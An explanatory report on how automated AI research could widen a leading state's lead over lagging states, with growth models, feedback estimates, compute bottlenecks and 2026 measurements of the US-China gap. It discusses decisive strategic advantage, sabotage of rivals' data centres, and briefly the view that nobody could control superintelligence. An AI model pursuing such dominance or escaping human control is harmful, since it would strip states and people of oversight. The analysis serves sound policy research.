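# How a Leader's Automated AI Research Could Disempower a Lagging State, and What That State Can Do

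## Leaders, lagging states and automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, test and train better AI systems. The leading AI companies are openly trying to achieve it. If it makes AI progress much faster, the leader (the state whose developers have the most capable AI at a given time) might pull away from a lagging state and then be able to dictate terms to it. Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the leader and China as the lagging state, but the same reasoning applies if the positions are reversed. It also applies to middle powers, which have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot build frontier AI (the most capable AI) on their own.

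The worry rests on a chain of six claims:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. AI progress speeds up as a result.
3. The gap in capability between the leader and the lagging state widens.
4. The lagging state cannot copy or steal fast enough to close it.
5. The leader turns its better AI into military, economic or political power over the lagging state.
6. The lagging state, seeing this coming, has to choose a strategy in advance: race, attack, negotiate or find partners.

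Any of these claims could be false. If each of the first five had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. The sixth could hold even if the others don't, because a government that expects to lose everything may do something drastic even if it is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point about nuclear forces, arguing that even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

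### From automated research to a wider gap

AI research starts when a researcher proposes an idea, such as a new way of generating practice problems for a model, and an engineer turns it into code. The team then runs experiments, usually on small models, and drops whatever does not help. The ideas that help go into a training run, in which many chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Experiments and training runs both use compute, the computing power available for AI work, and adding researchers does not provide more of it.

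This work can be partly or fully automated. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, but people still step in when the systems go wrong. Full automation means progress no longer needs people. The difference matters because the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at the old speed, and the steps had to happen one after another, even infinitely fast AI doing the rest would make the whole process only five times faster.

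The case that automation would accelerate AI research rests mainly on the number of researchers it could add. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes many copies of an automated researcher working in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as there was compute to run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the compute of a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This workforce would build better AI, which would in turn make the workforce larger and more skilled. An intelligence explosion is an extreme version of this loop, in which years of progress take months or less. The paper concentrates on software because the loop is fastest there. A company can use an improved model for research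 almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build.

The loop could also lose momentum. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments may run short of compute or data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs can't be rushed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of how far it would speed up AI development. So even if AI takes over AI research, explosive progress may not follow.

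If AI progress speeds up for both the leader and a lagging state, whether the lagging state falls further behind depends on what one measures. The time lag is how many months after the leader it reaches the same capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. The gap can grow even if the lag stays the same, just as a car thirty seconds behind another is about 170 metres back when both travel at 20 km/h, but a kilometre back when both travel at 120 km/h. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's speed.

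If the lag stays constant at a few months, the leader has only that long to exploit any particular advantage before the lagging state's AI can invent the same thing. The leader would have longer if the lag grew because its better AI also did better research. Whether this happens depends on how fast each programme grows. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs the early lead faded, while in others a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was sufficient for extreme dominance but not necessary, because widespread use of AI and reinvestment of the profits could also produce it. Slow AI progress would therefore not be enough to make a lagging state safe.

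Technological leads have usually shrunk because others buy, imitate or steal what the leader has. AI is unusually easy to steal in one respect, because whoever copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson considers several objections to the idea that one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, and the one he finds fairly convincing is that technology would spread in these ways. A reader replies in a comment under the essay that spies depend on people who know secrets, and a fully automated laboratory may have no such people left. This reply is weaker for the years before full automation, when thousands of employees still know how everything works.

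### Power and disempowerment

A leader with much better AI does not automatically have power over anyone. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, but they also list possible obstacles, including slow physical experiments and supply chains for specialised materials. Another obstacle is political, since the best AI may belong to companies that sell it to customers everywhere, in which case no single government directs it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that many different parties usually end up controlling a new technology.

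If the leader manages the conversion, the lagging state risks disempowerment, which means losing some or all of its ability to protect its core interests against the leader's will. Those interests include its territory, its political system and the safety and livelihood of its people. Writers on AI also use "disempowerment" for a separate danger, that of humanity losing control to AI systems.

The mildest form of disempowerment is reduced influence. The lagging state still governs itself and can still refuse the leader, but the leader loses less from its refusal and gains less from its cooperation than before.

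Dependence goes further, because the state needs something that the leader can withhold, such as access to frontier models. Dependence need not be humiliating. The United Arab Emirates gave up hope of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the country used its capital, energy and location to win substantial concessions, and is "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That standing lasts as long as the United States wants what the Emirates offer.

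A state that has lost its sovereignty has no such bargaining power. It may keep its flag and parliament, but the leader can override its decisions on its own territory, and it has no recourse.

Much of the literature uses a more demanding concept, the decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A leader with that advantage could strip every other state of its sovereignty, including a nuclear-armed rival, though it might choose not to. It would need far less to disempower one particular country. A small economy that runs on the leader's AI could be at the leader's mercy even if the leader were far from able to disempower China or Russia. An argument that nobody will ever dominate the world therefore gives the small economy little reassurance.

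### Superpowers and middle powers

A lagging nuclear-armed superpower is in a very different position from a lagging middle power. China, if it is behind, has the industry to try to catch up and the means to attack or sabotage the leader's programme. It also has a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear first strike with unacceptable damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. It is disputed whether superintelligence could do this. Until it does, a lagging superpower can lose a great deal of influence and still refuse the demands that matter most to it.

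*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that middle powers have little chance of competing with a superpower in AI development and little ability to make it stop. One remaining option is to side with a superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to win the race, keep control of the AI it built and avoid a catastrophic war. Even then, the middle power would have no defence if the superpower later chose to violate its sovereignty, a problem China would not have if its own side won.

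The line between the two is not sharp, since Britain and France have nuclear weapons but are still middle powers in this sense. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against trying to build their own frontier AI. It suggests that they keep a nuclear second strike, if they have one, for bargaining power, and that they build factories, robots and other physical industry that powerful AI will need.

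A lagging state's response is hard to time. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower gains most by acting while the gap is still small, but that is also when there is the least evidence of danger. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability is harder to count than missiles, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is something concrete to point to. A government might therefore never choose a strategy, or choose one only after its better options are gone.

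### History of the idea

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His argument was about machines surpassing people and did not address rivalry between states.

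Bostrom added competition between projects to the argument. In Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the others is big enough, and faster progress makes the lead bigger. Leading projects in the past had typically been a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the first one reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to the same guide, answered that technologies normally spread. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This objection is strong when the competitor is a small team, but much weaker when it is the United States or China, since each starts with a large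 share of the world economy and would need a far smaller jump in productivity.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that change of scale in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The essays present superintelligence as a contest between the United States and China in which a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Their main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. With a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years, the American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Whether a few months' lead in AI would amount to decades of better weapons depends on how fast AI can invent them and factories can build them. Iraq also had no nuclear deterrent, though Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would overcome one. He also warns that China could outbuild the United States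 in power supply and steal its algorithms, or even the finished model, so he expects the American lead to vanish unless the laboratories improve their security.

From 2025, more of the writing dealt with how a lagging state would respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed that rivals would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Later that year Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert opinion into camps and named the view behind the six-link argument the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents hold that automated research makes a small lead insurmountable, that this lead gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and that the leader can then easily neutralise its opponents and shut down their AI programmes.

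The two rival camps reject different steps of the argument. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" mostly agree about the speed of progress but do not believe anyone will be able to control superintelligence, so they expect the leader to lose its independence along with everyone else. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work people do now, possibly nearly all of it, but never to give one state the military technology to prevail over all the others.

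## How automated research can widen a lead

Whether automated research widens the gap between a leader and its rivals depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, how much compute each state has, and how far AI can improve before it runs into limits. Exponential growth alone is not enough to widen the gap, though adherents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expect automated research to bring exponentially compounding progress, after which any gap could only grow. A model simple enough to work through by hand shows how these factors affect the gap. It begins with two states that have both fully automated their AI research, and it leaves out copying and theft, which could let the lagging state benefit from the leader's progress.

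### Growth below, at and above r = 1

Let A stand for the efficiency of a state's AI, meaning how much useful work it does per unit of compute. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. A common starting point, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail, is the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, this speed is multiplied by 2^r.

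Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

- At r = 1 that factor is 1, so doublings come at regular intervals. This is exponential growth.
- At r = 0.5 each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. A keeps rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.
- At r = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes eight months, the next ones take four, two and one, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen months.

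In the last case the model "blows up", meaning that A becomes infinite on a definite date, t*. This happens for every r above 1, but t* is later when r is only slightly above 1.

Real quantities don't behave like this for long. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). That date has passed without this happening. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to reach infinity. Their proponents claim only that such a curve might fit well over some large range of improvement, until some factor the equation omits becomes dominant.

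### Where r comes from

So far r is just a number. To connect it to research, Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ describes crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and need coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of research. With λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

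The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, a research staff of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

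With human researchers, better AI does not by itself enlarge the staff. Full automation changes this, because research labour becomes compute times efficiency, L = C·A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β, so the outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Better AI supplies more researchers, and progress accelerates if those researchers add more than the growing difficulty of the work takes away. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.1 and the model eventually blows up. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, r is 0.7 and progress slows down even though humans are not a bottleneck.

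### Two rivals on the same curve

If two states follow the same curve and the lagging state is τ months behind, it reaches every level of A exactly τ months after the leader, so the time lag never changes. But r determines how the capability gap, measured as the leader's A divided by the lagging state's, changes over time.

If r is below 1, the ratio of the leader's A to the lagging state's shrinks. At r = 0.5, A grows with the square of time, so if the lagging state is six months behind, the ratio is 4 after the leader's first year but only about 1.2 after its fifth. If r equals 1, the ratio is constant. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of about 2.5. The absolute difference widens in both cases, because each percentage point of growth adds more when A is large. An adherent of the dominance doctrine who expects exponential progress is therefore right that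 the gap grows in absolute terms, but the lagging state does not fall further behind in relative terms.

For r above 1 the ratio grows without limit. It equals

((t* − t + τ)/(t* − t))^(1/(r − 1))

where t* − t is the time left before the leader's curve blows up. With r = 2 and a lag of six months, the exponent is 1 and the arithmetic is easy. Twelve months before t* the ratio is 18/12, or 1.5. Six months before, it is 12/6, or 2. One month before, it is 7/1, or 7.

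A value of 2 is extreme, though, because it would require researchers who never hindered one another and ideas that never got harder to find. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 and β to be above 0, which keeps r below 2. The averages of historical estimates that Chan and colleagues use imply r = 1.39, and the table adds that case.

| Months before t* | Ratio at r = 2 | Ratio at r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
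| 6 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 7 | 147 |

Weaker feedback gives a bigger gap because a curve with weaker feedback takes longer to blow up and is already steep well before it does. Twelve months before t*, the next doubling of A takes under three months at r = 1.39 and six months at r = 2. Strong feedback still brings the crisis sooner. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, t* is nine months away at r = 2 and 19 months away at r = 1.39.

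### Unequal compute

So far, the two states have had equal compute. In the research equation, C^λ multiplies the speed of progress at every level of A, so the time a state needs to reach a given level scales as C^(−λ). A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute takes about 2.24 times as long if λ = 0.5, and five times as long if λ = 1. Crowding helps the rival because much of the leader's extra research effort duplicates other work.

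Unequal compute also makes the time lag grow. Suppose both states start at the same level and λ is 0.5. The rival takes about 27 months to get where the leader was after 12, a lag of 15 months. It takes about 54 months to get where the leader was after 24, a lag of 30 months.

This is true even if r is below 1, in which case a head start alone would fade. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1 (so that r = 0.5), a leader with five times the chips has AI that is five times as efficient in the long run, regardless of who started first. Because the number of AI workers is compute times efficiency, the leader then has 25 times the AI workforce. A lagging state with few chips therefore has reason to worry even if there is never an intelligence explosion.

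### Ceilings and temporary gaps

A can't rise forever. Its growth might be limited by what any algorithm can do with a given chip, by what neural networks can do as a method, or by the available training data. Ord adds that an explosion might stall much earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

A ceiling on progress would let the lagging state catch up. Suppose that, on the curve with r = 2 and a six-month lag, progress stops at the level the leader reaches one month before t*. At that point the leader is ahead by a factor of 7. The lagging state keeps improving, so the ratio falls to 4 after three months and to 2 after five, and the two states are level after six. Counting the time before it reached the ceiling, the leader is at least twice as efficient for ten months.

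The gap was temporary, so its importance depends on whether the leader could use it before it closed. Ten months might be enough to break into a rival's computer networks, but probably not to build a fleet. The leader might also use those months to keep the rival from ever reaching the ceiling, for example by sabotaging its data centres, in which case the gap would not close on schedule.

The two states' progress might also stop at different levels. If training data sets the limit, and the leader has data the lagging state cannot get, the lagging state will stop at a lower level. Even if both states reach the same efficiency, a leader with five times the chips will be more powerful because it can run five times as many AI workers.

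Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double their performance. AI is also likely to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and the parts that improve least then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows. A leader could widen its lead during a spurt and lose most of its advantage afterwards.

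### Generation time

In the equations, improvement is continuous, with every gain going back into research the instant it appears. Real feedback comes in rounds. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI, a round might be designing and training a new model, which takes months. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

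This makes it much harder for A to become infinite in a finite time. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A can grow enormously but cannot become infinite. A could become infinite only if the rounds shortened fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, would be short enough, because they would all be over within two years. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would not, however much AI improved in each, because their total length grows without limit.

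Generation times are unlikely to fall to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. Better methods for the main training run take months to yield gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how far the feedback can amplify it. Chan and colleagues suggest that improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or making training more efficient, could shorten the wait for long training runs, but they think it is unclear how far either can go.

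The lagging state can fall far behind even if A never becomes infinite, because growth can be faster than exponential and still stay finite. Suppose A grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. Ord shows that this pattern has no t*, since A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. If the lagging state followed the same path six months behind, the leader's A would be about 6 times as large as the lagging state's after half a year and about 220 times as large after a year.

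The ratio stops widening once generations reach a minimum length. Ord's best guess is that AI progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. During the fast exponential phase, the ratio is constant again, but at a higher level than before, which depends on how many generations fit into the lag. If each generation doubles A and takes three months, a state six months behind is two generations behind and faces a ratio of 4. If each generation takes three weeks, the state is almost nine generations behind and the ratio is about 400.

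### Would research run short of compute?

Jones's equation treats labour as the only input to research, but automated researchers also need compute for experiments. A million of them sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quantifies this objection using a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. Its key parameter, ρ, is negative when neither input can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This limit is very sensitive to ρ. If the two inputs have equal weight, it is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 at ρ = −0.2 but only 2 at ρ = −1. Epoch AI, a research group whose version of the argument Forethought discusses, concludes that an acceleration driven by software could last only until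 compute became the bottleneck, but concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how strong the bottleneck is.

One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds if small experiments remain informative, but not if a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, because experiments would then grow as fast as efficiency improves. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, which supports the reply, but small experiments may miss ideas that work only at scale.

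Another reply is that the figure of 30 assumes companies today have about the right mix of researchers and chips. By the same formula, a company with the same chips and only one slow researcher could never become more than 30 times faster, however many brilliant researchers it added, which is clearly wrong. If companies today have too few good researchers for their chips, which is possible given how fast they have been adding compute, the true limit is higher than 30.

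The data don't settle whether research labour can stand in for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, but they add that nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way.

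A compute bottleneck has mixed effects on the gap between two states. It slows the leader, which keeps the ratio between them lower for any given time lag, but it also makes chips the scarce resource. If progress were proportional to the number of experiments, a state with a fifth of the compute would take five times as long to reach any given level, and more or better AI researchers would not help it much.

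### Tasks that resist automation

The model also assumed that AI does all of the research. While people still do some of it, small differences in automation can produce large differences in speed. If people do a fifth of the work, as in the earlier example, research can go at most five times as fast as it did before automation. A leader that has cut the human share to a twentieth can go up to 20 times as fast.

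Tadepalli builds this into a model in which AI must both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learn more of the tasks that only people can do now. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the AI workforce does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over new tasks from the evaluation organisation METR's data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling would let AI take over roughly 60% of the research that still needs people, which is comfortably fast enough for an explosion. But efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

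This may be too optimistic about hard-to-automate work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and much of a research leader's work is not. On the other hand, the model doesn't include the possibility of full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

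### Estimates of the feedback

Most empirical studies estimate λ/β and, confusingly, also call it r. Both measures exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values otherwise differ. The ratio λ/β is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Some of the most widely used figures come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compares them with a new estimate and two older ones, one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and the other by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

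| Estimate | Field | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it. Tadepalli's figure is close to 1 because AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient per year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out the compute used for experiments. Forethought's *Once AI research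 is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives about a 50% chance that feedback through software alone could sustain an acceleration. The chances it gives are higher for feedback through better chip designs (65%) and through building more chips (80%), but those loops are slower.

Chan and colleagues use the Ho and Whitfill estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress could accelerate. They average the figures for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months AI progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start. However, this is less than two months before the blow-up, where the model breaks down. Also, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of crowding. If λ is lowered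 to 1 and the ratio λ/β is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still fast but gives a government half a year longer to react.

Estimates of λ/β could be too high or too low. The historical data come from a period when compute was growing very quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips. If so, λ/β would be lower with compute held constant. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise λ/β. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments to replace them.

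The data are also harder to apply to rival states because they come from a field in which companies and universities learned from one another. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting authors on published papers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that shared improvements can make a field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A leader that worked in secret to protect its advantage might have weaker feedback than the historical figures suggest, though its rivals would also learn less from it.

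The feedback does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. In September 2026, their rough estimate of the gain per point was 9%, and rising.

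Outside investment could add to the feedback. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to a blow-up within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research.

### Efficiency is not strategic usefulness

In the model, A measures efficiency, so a ratio of 7 means that the leader gets seven times as much AI labour from each chip. It does not mean that the leader's AI is seven times as clever or its army seven times as strong. Ord points out that models of this type describe a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. The difference matters because more workers can't always replace better ones. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original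 GPT models. The model could therefore understate the gap, since the leader's AI might become more intelligent as well as more efficient.

It could also overstate the gap, since AI may get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. A computer can check within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems endlessly. It gets far less practice at judging how a foreign government will react to a threat, because the answer may take years to arrive and may never be clear. A leader could go through an explosion in research efficiency while its diplomats and generals gained little.

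The size of a lead in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it, and more than one scale can be valid. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the lagging program stayed a constant amount of time behind, the leader's advantage in Elo points would stay the same, while the difference in their odds would keep growing.

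The ratio may matter less to a lagging state than whether the leader can do something the lagging state cannot. Seven times as many AI analysts studying the same satellite photographs might find little that the first group had missed. But an AI only slightly better than its rivals could matter a great deal if it could break into a command network that had kept all of them out, even if the lagging state had an equally capable AI six months later.

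## How large the gap is today and how much research is automated

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models several months behind the best American ones, with no clear sign that the lag is growing. Over the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic automated much more of their own research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this automation has begun to affect the lag, because they can measure the lag only on released models, and companies choose what to publish about their automation.

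### The time lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides the longest record of the gap. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures depend on how one matches the leader's models with the lagging state's. Suppose that in January the leader releases a model that scores 150, in July it releases one that scores 160, and in October the lagging state releases one that scores 155. The lag is nine months counting from the January model and three counting from the July model. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare smooth trend lines. The leader's trend line would reach 155 in April, for a lag of six months.

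Epoch also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This is a rough stand-in for the national gap, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch's estimate the previous October was three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The matching problem may explain part of the difference between the four-month and seven-month figures, since the frontier moves in jumps.

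The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, used its own tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors, but its estimate is close to Epoch's long-run average.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close much of the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and cost 40% less. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June, so K3 had beaten the previous generation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. For a lagging state worried about its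 security, that result matters more than a ranking of chat answers.

According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Even a gap this small can represent months of work. On Epoch's index, where GPT-5.2 Pro scores 152, 2.7% would be about 4 points, or more than three months of progress at the frontier.

None of this shows a clear change in the time lag since early 2025, but the capability gap has probably grown. Models that reason at length before answering appeared in September 2024, and the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag amounts to a gap of 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

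### Unreleased models and compute

All of these comparisons use released models. If an American company withholds a model for four months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true lag is four months longer than the public one. Leading companies do hold models back. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so outsiders don't know how much the public lag differs from the true one. Internal models matter most for automated research because a company can use them to build the next generation before releasing them.

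The American lead is much clearer in compute. In a survey of large AI computing clusters as of May 2025, Epoch AI found about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. American export controls aim to preserve this five-to-one ratio. It is only a rough guide to the current gap, because the figures are a year and a half old, the survey covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

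The lag has been surprisingly steady given that ratio. In the previous section's model, a rival that has a fifth of the leader's compute and cannot copy the leader is 15 months behind after the leader's first year and keeps losing ground. But Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind since 2023. Either extra compute has produced less progress than assumed in the model, or imitation has made up much of the difference.

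Automated research could worsen the effects of a chip shortage, because better AI might also choose better experiments. Suppose that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every three months and that Chinese models were six months behind. They would then be a quarter as efficient as American ones. With a fifth of the compute as well, China would run a twentieth as many useful experiments as the US.

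### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has the most detailed figures. It covers agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI estimates that when staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Performance varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

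These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the AI as researchers learn which tasks agents handle well, and The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks did change. AI also does some of the grading. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

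In OpenAI's interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and main stage of training. If that is right, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour.

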